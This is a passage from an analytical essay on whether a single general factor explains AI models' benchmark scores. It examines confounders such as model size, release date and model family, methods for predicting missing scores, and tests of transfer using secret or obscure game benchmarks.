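The logits may have caused part of the split. Before taking them, the thesis adjusts scores for guessing, which stretches differences among scores just above the guessing level. On a subtask with two answer options, an improvement from 51 to 52 percent counts about nine times as much as one from 75 to 76 percent. With 250 questions, chance typically moves a score near 50 percent by about 3 points, so the transformation magnifies noise among the weakest AI models. The thesis also allows its factors to correlate, so a general factor could still underlie two factors with about 40 percent each.

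Including size improved the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards good fit and penalises extra parameters, from 222,038 to 218,743 (lower is better). The RMSEA, another measure of fit, worsened slightly, from 0.062 to 0.068. The lower AIC shows that knowing an AI model's size helps to predict its scores, which supporters of a general ability would also expect.

#### What grows with size

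Hardy and colleagues used the same leaderboard to study which factors increase with size. They used their bifactor model to estimate how much each factor rises when the number of parameters grows tenfold. Their regression controlled for the type of training and for who had submitted the AI model.

| Factor | Change per tenfold increase in size | Reliability of the slope |
|---|---|---|
| General | 1.05 | 0.97 |
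| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| MATH Level 5 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| BBH (difficult reasoning) | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| IFEval (instruction following) | −0.08 | 0.39 |

Larger AI models do better on science and mathematics benchmarks mostly because size raises the general factor that the benchmarks share. The exception is MMLU-Pro, whose own factor also rises with size, presumably because a larger network can store more facts. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), which estimates the best scores attainable at each size and date, similarly finds that size still limits performance on MMLU-Pro, even with further training after the initial stage.

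The reliability of 0.97 measures how consistent the slope is across repeated fits with different tasks, not how much of the general factor size explains. It is the squared slope divided by the sum of the squared slope and its variance across those fits. A value of 0.97 means that the slope typically varied by about 0.18 around its average of 1.05.

Hardy and colleagues report a reliability of only 0.53 for ordinary benchmark scores. That figure measures how much the effect of model size varies between benchmarks, contributors and kinds of model, so they warn that the two numbers aren't directly interchangeable. Some of the instability in the raw scores arises because benchmarks respond differently to size.

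### Release date

Krakauer controlled for date by analysing separate periods and by removing the time trend from the pooled data. The "fall" in the title *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* is the drop from 92 to 64 percent on four benchmarks. The drop followed the arrival of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, which work through a problem at length before answering.

The 64 percent comes from only four AI models, too few to measure a decline. If four AI models took four unrelated benchmarks with normally distributed scores, the first component would capture between 50 and 67 percent of the variance on average. The 64 percent is therefore compatible with no general factor, and also with a strong one that looked weak by chance in this small sample. With eight AI models, as in the period that gave 92 percent, unrelated benchmarks would give at most about 53 percent on average,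 so the 92 percent reflects a real pattern.

Krakauer also suggests that a second eigenvalue of 1.88 in the last group may indicate a new dimension, but says this needs more data. The reported value is too high, because the eigenvalues of four benchmarks must add up to 4, and a first component with 64 percent of the variance leaves only 1.44 for the other three.

A comparison on five benchmarks, with seven AI models in each group, is somewhat better. The first component captured 92 percent of the variance in the period to March 2024 and 77 percent in the next period. In both periods, it was larger than nearly all the first components from shuffled data, but the second component did not pass the same test. Krakauer argues that date can't explain the decline, since AI models within a period differ by only a few months. But the first period lasted 13 months and the second only six, and a longer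 period includes more progress, which by itself raises the correlations.

#### Benchmarks that become too easy

A benchmark is saturated when the best AI models score close to the maximum. Krakauer uses 90 percent as the threshold and estimates that scores on MMLU are levelling off at about 94 percent. Saturation alone lowers a benchmark's correlations with other benchmarks, because real differences between models' scores shrink while chance still affects which tasks each model passes.

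Suppose four benchmarks, each with 200 tasks, measure exactly the same ability. At first, the AI models' true pass rates average 60 percent with a standard deviation of 15 points. Chance adds about 3 points of noise, so any two benchmarks correlate at 0.95 and the first component captures 97 percent of the variance. Later, the true pass rates average 95 percent with a standard deviation of 2 points. The noise is now about 1.5 points, so the correlation falls to 0.63 and the first component captures 72 percent. A researcher could mistake this drop for specialisation, although a single ability still determines every true pass rate.

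Replacing old benchmarks with harder ones restores the differences between AI models' scores, but it also changes the set of tests. A comparison over several years therefore has to use either the same benchmarks, which become less informative over time, or different benchmarks at different times.

#### Removing the trend

Krakauer's second method used all 19 AI models with scores on the five benchmarks. A linear fit on release date explained 47 percent of the variance in scores on GSM8K (school mathematics) and 72 percent on GPQA Diamond. If only release date connected the two benchmarks, their scores would correlate at √(0.47 × 0.72), or 0.58.

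After Krakauer removed the lines, all ten correlations between the residuals were still positive. They ranged from 0.47 for GSM8K and GPQA Diamond to 0.90 for GSM8K and HumanEval (coding), and averaged 0.71. The first component captured 77 percent of the variance, down from 90 percent, and parallel analysis still supported only one factor.

The trend-free figure of 77 percent matches the figure for the later period, which Krakauer treats as confirmation that AI models have become less alike in their strengths. The match may well be a coincidence, because the trend-free figure comes from old and new models together. If both methods measured the same thing, it should fall between the earlier period's 92 percent and the later period's 77 percent.

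#### A larger and more recent sample

*One Capability or Many?* applies the second method to a leaderboard from July 2026. It uses 96 configurations with scores on all 12 benchmarks, where each configuration is an AI model with a particular reasoning setting. Release date accounts for 50 percent of the variation in the dominant factor. The paper then removes a straight-line trend in release date from every benchmark, and parallel analysis again indicates one factor.

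That factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5 to 59.6 percent. This drop of 14.9 points is very uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33. With only one configuration for each of the 89 AI models, the share started higher, at 90.2 percent, and fell by 24.1 points.

Among 58 configurations with known training compute (the total amount of calculation used in training), removing date lowered the share by 16.5 points, but removing date and compute together lowered it by only 9.3. Removing compute as well can't restore variation that removing date took out, so the share can be higher with both removed only because the other factors lost proportionally more. The share is therefore a poor measure of how much general variation a control has removed. The paper suggests that date and compute divide their effect between them because later AI models are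 also larger, but this doesn't explain the smaller drop.

Across the studies, the results look like this:

| Analysis | Cases | Removed | First component or factor before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Quantifying construct validity* | 4,395 | Size | 62% | 49% |
| Krakauer, five benchmarks | 19 | Date | 90% | 77% |
| Krakauer, four benchmarks | 22 | Date | 93% | 81% |
| *One Capability or Many?*, all configurations | 96 | Date | 74.5% | 59.6% |
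| *One Capability or Many?*, one per AI model | 89 | Date | 90.2% | 66.1% |

The first three rows give shares of the total variance and the last two give shares of the common variance, so figures should be compared only within a row. The factor shrinks in every row but remains by far the largest.

Both date studies removed only straight-line trends, which probably makes the factor look more resilient than it is. If AI models improved slowly at first and quickly later, a straight line would predict scores that are too low at both ends of the period and too high in the middle. All the benchmarks would share this pattern of errors, so their residuals would correlate. *One Capability or Many?* mentions adjusting for a curved trend as a check that remains to be done.

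A cleaner test would include many more AI models than Krakauer's seven, all released within a few months of one another. Gaps in the data make factor analysis difficult even when the models span a longer period. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) puts 757 AI models on one scale and finds a rank correlation of 0.88 between capability and release date. But different benchmarks cover such different sets of models that the correlations left over after fitting the scale are too sparse for a factor analysis, so the paper leaves open whether capability has one dimension or several.

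### Family

Besides fine-tunes (existing AI models trained a little further), leaderboards contain merges, which combine the parameters of two or more models, and quantised copies, which store the parameters less precisely to save memory. Each of these derived models has its own row, but its results are mostly determined by the model or models it was made from.

Suppose 1,000 entries descend from 50 base models, 20 from each, and family accounts for 90 percent of the variation on every test. For estimating the correlation between two unrelated tests, these entries provide only about as much information as 60 independent AI models. Chance would typically produce a correlation of about 0.13, positive or negative, rather than the 0.03 expected if all 1,000 entries were independent. If one popular base model happens to be good at both chemistry and poetry, its descendants tend to be good at both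 too, which can make the two abilities look related in general.

Coincidences of this kind produce negative correlations as often as positive ones, so they can't explain why nearly all benchmarks correlate positively. Differences between families could explain it if some families score higher overall than others, as the two generations do in the pooling example. A researcher needs to know how much of the variation in scores lies between families.

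#### How much variation lies between families

Hardy and colleagues divided the variation in Open LLM Leaderboard scores among four model characteristics and their combinations. "Architecture" is the base design and its generation. "Deployment" covers the type of further training and technical choices such as quantisation. "Contributor" is mainly the account that submitted the model, together with whether the model and its base are still available.

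| Source | Share of the variance in scores |
|---|---|
| Benchmark (some are harder than others) | 43.1% |
| Contributor | 8.6% |
| Architecture | 4.2% |
| Deployment | 1.9% |
| Combinations of the last three | 12.5% |
| Combinations that involve the benchmark | 14.8% |
| Remainder | 15.0% |

Contributor matters about twice as much as architecture. The gap is smaller in a simpler analysis without combinations (13.8 versus 10.1 percent), but contributor still matters more however finely the researchers define the groups. They don't attribute this to particular people. Accounts differ in training data, computing budgets and tuning methods, and the leaderboard doesn't record most of those differences.

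The table also gives a rough idea of how much general variation would survive a control for family. Contributor, architecture, deployment and their combinations raise or lower an AI model's scores on all six benchmarks together, and these shared effects account for about 27 percent of the variance. About 16 of those 27 points come from contributor, architecture and their combination. So about three fifths of the general variation lies between groups of related AI models, and the remaining two fifths would survive the control. These proportions are approximate, because many combinations have few members and Hardy and colleagues advise against relying on the exact figures for combinations.

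Accounting for size, training type and contributor also changed the rankings only modestly, except at the top. Rankings by the resulting general factor had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the official leaderboard. About 90 percent of the models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one model in the top hundredth did. The general factor can therefore separate strong AI models from weak ones much more reliably than it can identify the best.

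#### Shared mistakes

Related AI models should make the same mistakes as well as get similar scores. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this with multiple-choice questions from two leaderboards. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

| Leaderboard | AI models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
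|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Random choice is a weak baseline, because many questions have one especially tempting wrong answer. If 70 percent of wrong answers went to one option, 20 percent to another and 10 percent to the third, two unrelated AI models that both answered wrongly would agree 54 percent of the time. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter baseline. For each pair of models, it uses all the other models to estimate how often two wrong answers to the same question match.

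Comparing related pairs of models with unrelated pairs is more informative than looking at the averages, because a tempting option affects both kinds of pair. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, Kim and colleagues found that agreement was 7.6 percentage points higher for two models with the same architecture and 6.6 points higher for two from the same company, after controlling for accuracy and other characteristics. This is direct evidence that belonging to the same family makes models' results statistically dependent.

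More accurate AI models shared more mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. One possible reason is common training data. Another is that some of the questions strong models still get wrong have faulty answer keys, so several models may be marked wrong for giving the same correct answer.

Some family ties are also hidden. On HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that connects the two. A name-based filter like the one Ilić and Gignac used to remove near-duplicates would have counted them as independent.

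### Confounder or cause

All these controls treat size, date and family as confounders, which is right if they raise each benchmark score separately and so make unrelated skills look connected. For example, a larger network might store more chemistry and more programming syntax, with no ability common to both. Controlling for size would then remove a misleading correlation.

Size may instead be a cause of general ability. A larger network might reason better, which might raise every score. Controlling for size would then remove part of the ability the researcher wants to study. The correlations would fall in this case too, so a fall isn't evidence against a general ability.

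The Oxford thesis's averages fit the second case well. If one ability has a loading of 0.8 on every subtask and nothing else connects the subtasks, they correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, the average in the thesis. If size accounts for 48 percent of the variation in that ability, removing size leaves a covariance of 0.64 × 0.52 = 0.33 between subtasks and a variance of 0.33 + 0.36 = 0.69 in each. The correlation then falls to 0.48, the thesis's average after removing size. The 48 percent is also close to the 47 percent of the dominant factor's variation that size explained in the raw scores.

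The calculation shows that the results don't favour interpreting the factor as a proxy for scale over interpreting it as a general ability that grows with scale. It doesn't prove that a single ability exists. Averages hide differences between subtasks, and parallel analysis in the thesis indicated five factors before controlling for size and six after. The thesis describes size as a cause of capabilities when it introduces its model, but later says that observational data can't establish causes.

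Release date raises a similar problem, because it stands in for improvements in data, algorithms and training methods. *One Capability or Many?* points out that controlling for date measures what the benchmarks still have in common once the date is known, and that this removes real progress. Contributor also reflects a mixture of causes, since a skilled team may produce AI models that really are better at everything.

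Whether to control therefore depends on the question. Someone choosing between AI models released in the same month needs to know whether models of the same age differ in general ability, so the date-adjusted results are relevant. If someone is asking whether progress since 2023 has been general, controlling for date would remove most of what they want to explain. A researcher estimating how certain a factor is should always account for family, because 20 near-copies of one model don't provide 20 independent observations.

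Even an experiment that varied only size would not settle the main disagreement. If developers trained the same design on the same data at ten different sizes, all the benchmark scores would probably rise together, whether size improved one general ability or gave the network room for thousands of separate skills.

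## What a general factor would mean for generalisation

It is tempting to read a general factor as proof that AI models generalise. If one number governs performance on every benchmark, an AI model that does well on the known ones should also do well on whatever comes next. But people use "generalisation" for three different things:

- **Score prediction:** forecasting an AI model's score on an existing benchmark that it hasn't taken.
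- **New kinds of task:** forecasting results on tasks unlike those in the table.
- **Training transfer:** improvement on one kind of task spreading to others when a developer trains only for that kind.

Factor analysis bears directly only on score prediction, because loadings describe how existing AI models' results on existing benchmarks vary together. To forecast results on a new kind of task, a researcher also needs the task's difficulty and discrimination, which the table of existing scores doesn't contain. Suppose an AI model has an ability of 1 and a new benchmark has a discrimination of 1. The expected pass rate is 73 percent if the difficulty is 0, but 12 percent if the difficulty is 3. Without knowing the difficulty, a researcher couldn't tell which pass rate to expect, even with a perfect estimate of ability. Ability estimates could predict how AI models would rank on the new benchmark,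 but only if that benchmark depends on the factor.

Factor loadings are calculated from differences between AI models, whereas training transfer is a change within one model. A high loading therefore doesn't show that training a model on one benchmark's tasks would improve its scores on others. Similarly, shoe size predicts reading ability among schoolchildren because both increase with age, not because one improves the other.

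### Predicting a missing score

Early forecasts of AI performance relied on size. Neural scaling laws relate an AI model's error in predicting text to its number of parameters, its training data and its computing power. In 2024, Ruan and colleagues introduced observational scaling laws, which replace size with scores that existing AI models have already earned. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* and Zeng and Papailiopoulos both describe the method, which works roughly like this:

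1. Take a group of AI models that have all been tested on the same standard benchmarks.
2. Use principal components to reduce each model's scores to a few numbers.
3. For each further benchmark of interest, fit a separate curve that predicts the score from those numbers.
4. Relate the numbers to the logarithm of training compute, so that the curve can also forecast a new AI model in a known family.

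Step 3 needs earlier AI models' scores on the same benchmark, so the method can forecast how a new AI model will do on an existing benchmark but can't forecast scores on a new one. The method also doesn't require a single factor. Ruan and colleagues' second component emphasised mathematics and coding, and their third mainly reflected programming.

#### Forecasts for newly released AI models

Ruan and colleagues' method needs every AI model to have taken the same standard benchmarks. Zeng and Papailiopoulos built a predictor, BenchPress, that works from whichever scores an AI model happens to have. It converts percentages to logits, puts all benchmarks on a common scale, and predicts each missing score as a sum:

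prediction = overall average + AI model's offset + benchmark's offset + correction

The AI model's offset is its general level on the benchmarks it has taken. The correction uses two more numbers per AI model to account for its particular strengths and weaknesses. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each AI model's scores, the median error in predicting them was 4.6 percentage points.

They also ran a more realistic test on 27 AI models released between DeepSeek R1 and GPT-5.1, each with more than 20 published scores. For each, they fitted BenchPress only to earlier models, then gave it a few of the new model's scores and used it to predict the rest. The median error was 9.20 points with one known score, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten.

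Those figures overstate the improvement, because each revealed score counts as a prediction with zero error. The more scores the researchers reveal, the more zeros go into the median. We can estimate the size of this effect for an AI model with 30 published scores, if the errors on hidden scores follow a bell curve:

| Known scores | Reported median error | Median error if hidden predictions never improved | Estimated median error on hidden scores alone |
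|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.20 | 9.2 | 9.6 |
| 5 | 4.83 | 7.4 | 6.2 |
| 10 | 2.57 | 4.5 | 5.4 |

On this estimate, the extra scores help, but most of the benefit comes from the first five. The last two columns are only a rough guide, because the true errors have more extreme values than a bell curve and the number of published scores varies.

An error of five or six points is small enough to help decide which expensive benchmarks to run, but too large to separate AI models with similar scores. In the test that hid half the scores, BenchPress correctly ordered 84 percent of model pairs on a typical benchmark, and 92 percent of pairs whose true scores differed by at least five points.

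#### Where the forecasts fail

BenchPress predicts scores best for an AI model that resembles others in the table. Its error varies about fortyfold between AI models, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos say it can't reliably predict scores for one with an unusual profile of strengths. When they removed every AI model whose scores correlated with the target's at 0.95 or more, predictions became significantly worse. Removing all AI models from the same developer had no clear effect, so similar scores seem to matter more than a shared developer.

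Predictions of benchmark scores are less accurate when the benchmark has few published scores, widely spread scores, or no similar benchmark in the table. They are also less accurate for weaker AI models and for models without reasoning training.

These failures show that the forecasts depend little on a general ability. If a single ability explained everything, close relatives would help only by reducing noise. BenchPress instead gets much of its accuracy from resemblance, as a film recommendation does when it relies on viewers with similar tastes.

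Zeng and Papailiopoulos also asked GPT-5.5 to predict the hidden scores from those of five similar AI models. Its median error was 4.70 points without the names of the models and benchmarks, about the same as BenchPress's. The error fell to 3.50 points when the names were included, perhaps partly because GPT-5.5 remembered some published results. Accurate prediction requires only that the scores follow regular patterns, whatever produced those patterns.

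### Predicting new kinds of task

#### Held-out subtasks

The Oxford thesis tested whether factors extracted from some BBH subtasks could predict scores on others. It compared its own statistical model, in which a language model's size influences several correlated factors, with principal components, the method used in observational scaling laws. Its model had a mean squared error of 1.156 on the held-out subtasks, compared with 1.473 for principal components, but this 22 percent reduction was not statistically significant.

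*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* gives a plausible reason to expect higher accuracy from a factor model than from principal components. Principal components are fitted to all the variation in the observed scores, including measurement error and quirks of particular subtasks. A factor model treats some of that variation as a remainder, so its factors should generalise better to unseen subtasks. But chance could explain the difference in accuracy, so the abstract isn't justified in presenting it as an established advantage.

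The experiment also provides little evidence about whether there is one factor or several, because both methods allow more than one. The held-out subtasks come from BBH, like the rest. Predicting sarcasm detection from logic puzzles is harder than predicting one logic puzzle from another, but all of BBH consists of short text problems chosen because they were difficult for language models.

#### Rating what a task demands

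For a new kind of task, a forecast has to start from the task's content. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this called ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"). It rates each task on 18 demands, from 0 (none) to 5 or more. Eleven are broad abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other minds, five are areas of knowledge, and the other two are how unusual the task is and how much work it involves. A nineteenth rating, from 0 to 100, measures how hard the answer is to guess.

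Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in a preprint with the same title, describe the procedure:

1. Experts write a rubric for each demand, with examples of every level.
2. An AI model, GPT-4o, applies the rubrics to 16,108 tasks of 63 kinds.
3. For each AI model under study, the researchers plot the share of tasks passed at each level of each demand. This gives a profile of 18 abilities that doesn't depend on how other AI models performed.
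4. They train a separate predictor, called an assessor, to estimate the chance that the AI model will pass a task with given ratings.

If an AI model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because its second ability is only 2 and the task demands 4. The ratings can therefore be used to explain a forecast as well as to calculate it.

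Zhou and colleagues tested this on 15 AI models, from the old Babbage-002 to OpenAI's o1. In the strictest comparison they report, they trained each assessor on some kinds of task and tested it on others. The AUC ranged from 0.73 for Llama 3.2 1B to 0.85 for GPT-4o. On new tasks of the kinds the assessors were trained on, it ranged from 0.78 to 0.88.

#### A single difficulty rating

Zhou and colleagues also tried a one-dimensional alternative. They asked GPT-4o how difficult each task was on a scale from 1 to 5 and trained assessors on that rating alone. These are the AUCs for seven of the 15 AI models on unseen kinds of task:

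| AI model | Single difficulty rating | ADeLe's 19 ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Babbage-002 | 0.553 | 0.757 |
| Davinci-002 | 0.638 | 0.745 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.699 | 0.795 |
| GPT-4o | 0.736 | 0.851 |
| o1-mini | 0.719 | 0.836 |
| o1 | 0.680 | 0.809 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.672 | 0.732 |

The supplement's caption for the single-rating results refers to unseen benchmarks, but its comparison average for ADeLe, 0.811, matches the results for unseen kinds of task. On familiar kinds of task, the single rating averaged 0.729 and ADeLe averaged 0.838.

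ADeLe Team concludes that a single dimension has limited power to explain and predict performance. The table supports this well for describing tasks. It is much weaker evidence that AI models have several abilities, because the single rating is one AI model's guess at difficulty, on a scale with only five values, rather than a fitted general factor.

If AI models differed only in general ability, one model's chance of passing would vary between tasks only with each task's difficulty and discrimination, because the model's ability would stay the same. A forecaster would therefore need good estimates of only those two properties. Nineteen detailed ratings could provide better estimates than one crude guess, and so predict the model's results better, even if a single general factor accounted for all the differences between models.

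Evidence that different demands cause failures in different AI models would count against a single ability. The supplement has some evidence of this. Among the ratings that most helped the assessors, logical reasoning ranked second for the Llama family and fifth for OpenAI's models, but it wasn't in the top ten for the distilled DeepSeek models, which learned from the output of a larger reasoning model. This fits the idea that reasoning training removes a particular weakness. But the families also differ in overall level, and the tasks that separate passes from failures are different for weak and strong AI models.

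A cleaner test would compare two versions of a common assessor, one in which AI models can differ only in their overall level and another in which each model can also respond differently to each demand. If the second version better predicted performance on unseen kinds of task, one ability would not be enough to explain the models' performance.

#### Entirely new benchmarks

Forecasts get worse when a whole benchmark is new. With DeepSeek-V3 instead of GPT-4o as the rater, ADeLe's average AUC was 0.835 on familiar kinds of task, 0.809 on unseen kinds and 0.739 on unseen benchmarks. For o1, the AUC on unseen benchmarks was only 0.673.

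Adding more ratings also stops improving predictions on unseen benchmarks. An assessor with only six of GPT-4o's ratings had an average AUC of 0.742 on these benchmarks, and one with eleven broader ratings had 0.745. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the larger sets overfit, and note that the most useful demands may differ from one benchmark to another. Forecasting performance in a new field therefore poses the same problem with demand ratings as with factors, because relations learned from one set of benchmarks may not hold in another.

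Some of the assessors' accuracy also has little to do with ability. They still reached 0.742 on familiar kinds of task and 0.644 on unseen benchmarks when they used only the ratings for how unusual a task is, how much work it involves and how hard its answer is to guess. An AI model may pass a question because the answer appears in its training data or because there are only two options, and neither would help it with an open-ended problem at work.

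### Does training in one field improve others?

Epoch AI describes a "deep" world, where one ability governs performance everywhere, and a "contingent" world, where developers improve each ability separately. The two differ in whether training on one subject improves performance on others. To test this directly, researchers could train one copy of an AI model on mathematics alone and a second copy on an equal amount of unrelated material, then compare them on other subjects. The second copy is necessary because extra training of any kind may change how a model formats its answers or how long it works on a problem.

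The factor model makes an exact prediction for this experiment. If training raises a single ability, each benchmark's logit should rise in proportion to its discrimination. Suppose the AI model starts at 50 percent on three benchmarks and the training raises mathematics to 73 percent:

| Benchmark | Discrimination | Score after training, one ability | Score after training, separate skills |
|---|---|---|---|
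| Mathematics | 1.5 | 73% | 73% |
| Coding | 1.2 | 69% | 50% |
| Reading | 0.8 | 63% | 50% |

A small gain in coding and none in reading would match neither column. It would suggest that mathematics and coding share some skills, as in Thomson's theory, or that one helps the other develop, as in mutualism. A fall in reading would be the hardest result to explain with a single ability, since more ability can't lower a score when all discriminations are positive.

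The instruction-tuned GPT-3 models that got worse at predicting ordinary text are an example of such a fall. This is evidence for the contingent world, but it doesn't show that training in mathematics would damage reading.

#### What reasoning training improved

Zhou and colleagues found that models trained to reason at length, such as o1 and the distilled DeepSeek models, had higher abilities in quantitative reasoning, logic and abstraction. These models were also better at understanding other minds and social situations, which the researchers call perhaps surprising. Scores on the knowledge scales, however, depended mostly on model size.

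An improvement in social understanding would be evidence for the deep world if the training consisted mainly of problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. The lack of a comparable gain in knowledge is evidence for several separate abilities. The results suggest a fairly general reasoning ability alongside a separate store of facts. However, they don't come from a controlled experiment, since the models differ in size, developer and training data. OpenAI also doesn't disclose o1's training data, which could have included social problems.

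#### Reinforcement learning and distant tasks

The largest question about transfer is how far the benefits of reinforcement learning spread beyond the tasks an AI model practises. In this kind of training, the model attempts tasks and whatever earns a reward is strengthened. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) treats the question as unresolved, and lists why benchmark scores correlate as a separate open question.

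It does reject the most pessimistic answer, that AI models are good only at what they have practised. On MirrorCode, a benchmark of writing large software packages from scratch, AI models do nearly as well in programming languages with little available material as in popular ones. They have also improved at puzzles from a game whose identity Epoch AI keeps secret, and which developers are unlikely to have used for training after the initial stage.

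Both findings favour the deep world to some extent. The result for programming languages is weaker evidence, because a program needs much the same design in any language. An AI model could transfer nearly all of its coding skill to an obscure language without getting better at anything except coding. The game is further from ordinary training tasks, but it is well known, so AI models have probably read about its rules and strategy.

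Epoch AI is less sure about tasks further from the training data, especially those whose results are hard to check. Performance may drop little even on those tasks, in which case practice would now be making AI models better at everything at once. The two findings are consistent with this possibility but don't test it.

### What it means for forecasts

If the general factor reflects a single ability, it should persist when developers change what they work on. A company that spent its whole budget on coding would also improve its models' performance in medicine and law. If the factor instead reflects broad investment, it should last only while developers continue to fund work in every area.

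A forecaster can't tell from past scores that the correlation between two skills is about to change. Suppose coding and video understanding are separate skills, but every developer has divided its budget between them in the same way, so scores on the two correlate at 0.9. If an AI model is two standard deviations above average in coding, the forecast for video is 1.8 standard deviations above average, with a typical error of 0.44. If a developer then puts its whole budget into coding, and its model scores two standard deviations above average there but only average in video, the forecast is wrong by 1.8 standard deviations, about four times the typical error.

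A few direct measurements would reveal the mistake. If the developer published even one video score, a predictor like BenchPress could lower its forecasts for other video benchmarks. The risk is greatest when a developer publishes only coding scores and forecasters use a general index to estimate the rest.

Developers have commercial reasons to specialise. Those who make downloadable AI models have smaller budgets than the leading laboratories, and Epoch AI suggests that they may concentrate on a few central fields, such as coding, and neglect many others of economic value. Popular benchmarks would then understate the gap between their models and the leaders'.

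Some evidence suggests that the relations between benchmarks are already changing over time. Zeng and Papailiopoulos divided their 84 AI models into thirds by release date and predicted the scores of each model in the newest third from three of its known scores. The predictions were significantly better when they fitted BenchPress to the middle third than when they fitted it to the oldest. Changing relations would explain this, but so would missing data, because few of the oldest models were tested on the newest benchmarks.

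Progress could remain broad for a long time even in the contingent world. Epoch AI points out that developers have the money and the adaptable designs to keep raising every benchmark, provided they can get suitable training data and enough computing power. It doubts that anything in principle prevents them from training for everything. But developers would have to pay for every improvement, with little help from generalisation, so general progress would depend on continued growth in revenue and investment. In the deep world, cutting spending on one field would do less harm, because work in other fields would still improve performance in that field.

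A ten-point rise in a capability index could mean that AI models have become better at unfamiliar work, or that developers have covered more kinds of familiar work. Epoch AI also suggests that gains on its index may come largely from models becoming able to reason coherently over longer stretches of text. If so, the index should predict performance on long tasks better than on short ones that require unfamiliar knowledge.

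### The unusual-benchmark test

Epoch AI has proposed testing whether the general factor predicts scores on an unusual benchmark that hasn't leaked into training data. This is hard to carry out because the benchmark must also be free of other obstacles, such as small images or awkward software, that could make a capable AI model fail. It must also be neither too easy nor too hard, because if every model scores close to zero, the scores can't correlate with anything.

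Release date could also produce the correlation by itself, so a convincing test would compare AI models of about the same age. But few leading models are released in any given month. With 20 models and an observed correlation of 0.5, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.77.

#### A secret game

Epoch AI has since built two benchmarks that come close to this design. One of them, *Mystery Game Puzzles* (2026), consists of 100 positions from a variant of a well-known game, each with a single best move. Epoch AI withholds the name of the game, the instructions, the positions and the models' answers to prevent developers from preparing for it.

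Keeping the tasks secret protects against leaks better than it protects against practice on similar tasks. The positions come from randomly generated games, so an AI model can't have memorised a published solution. But the benchmark closely resembles Epoch AI's chess puzzles, and practice at chess or similar games could raise a model's score without making it better at anything else. The small number of positions also makes scores noisy. If two AI models have true pass rates of 50 and 60 percent, chance typically moves the difference between their scores by 7 points.

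AI models have reportedly improved on these puzzles, even though developers probably didn't train them directly on the task. This improvement is weaker evidence than the correlation in the proposed test, because models have improved on almost everything over the same period.

#### An obscure board game

The other benchmark uses Earthborne Rangers, a board game in which players explore a wilderness. According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, the game is so obscure that AI models are unlikely to have memorised it, and it needs very little spatial reasoning. An experienced person takes two to four hours to play through the part used in the benchmark. AI models normally play it ten times, taking notes as they go. Their score is the number of objectives, out of 21, that they complete in the better of the last two playthroughs.

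Epoch AI plots these scores against its capabilities index, with a line showing the score the index predicts. An AI model above the line plays better than its general level suggests. This is nearly the comparison the proposed test requires, and it uses a game that developers had little reason to care about before the benchmark existed.

Such a test can also easily mislead, because with only 21 objectives, one discovery can look like a large gain in general ability. GPT-6 Astra scored far above earlier results, partly because it exploited a card that bypasses much of the game's strategy. The best human player had used the same card. Epoch AI then banned the card because the benchmark should measure broad learning, not the discovery of a single trick.

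Technical settings also had large effects. When a long game fills an AI model's working memory, software replaces the older material with a summary. Making these summaries earlier raised GPT-5.5's score by 13.3 percentage points and lowered Claude Fable 5's by 11.9. Differences this large could hide a strong correlation with the general factor or make a result falsely appear to be an exception.

The board game also illustrates the selection effect that Epoch AI suspected, in which benchmarks attract attention when the best AI models do badly on them. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) introduced the game in July and found little evidence that AI models learned from repeated play. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives in one setting when it had ten playthroughs instead of two, and leading AI models were scoring above the median person.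 If researchers had chosen unusual benchmarks in July because AI models failed on them, they would have underestimated how much the general factor predicts, and by October the same criterion would have excluded this game.

A high correlation on a better version of either game would count against the simplest contingent account, in which each skill improves only when developers work on it. The correlation could still come from overlapping skills, because even an unfamiliar game requires reading rules, remembering facts and planning ahead, and developers work on all of those. To distinguish overlapping skills from a single general ability, researchers would have to train an AI model on one of these skills alone and see whether its play improved more than that skill could explain.
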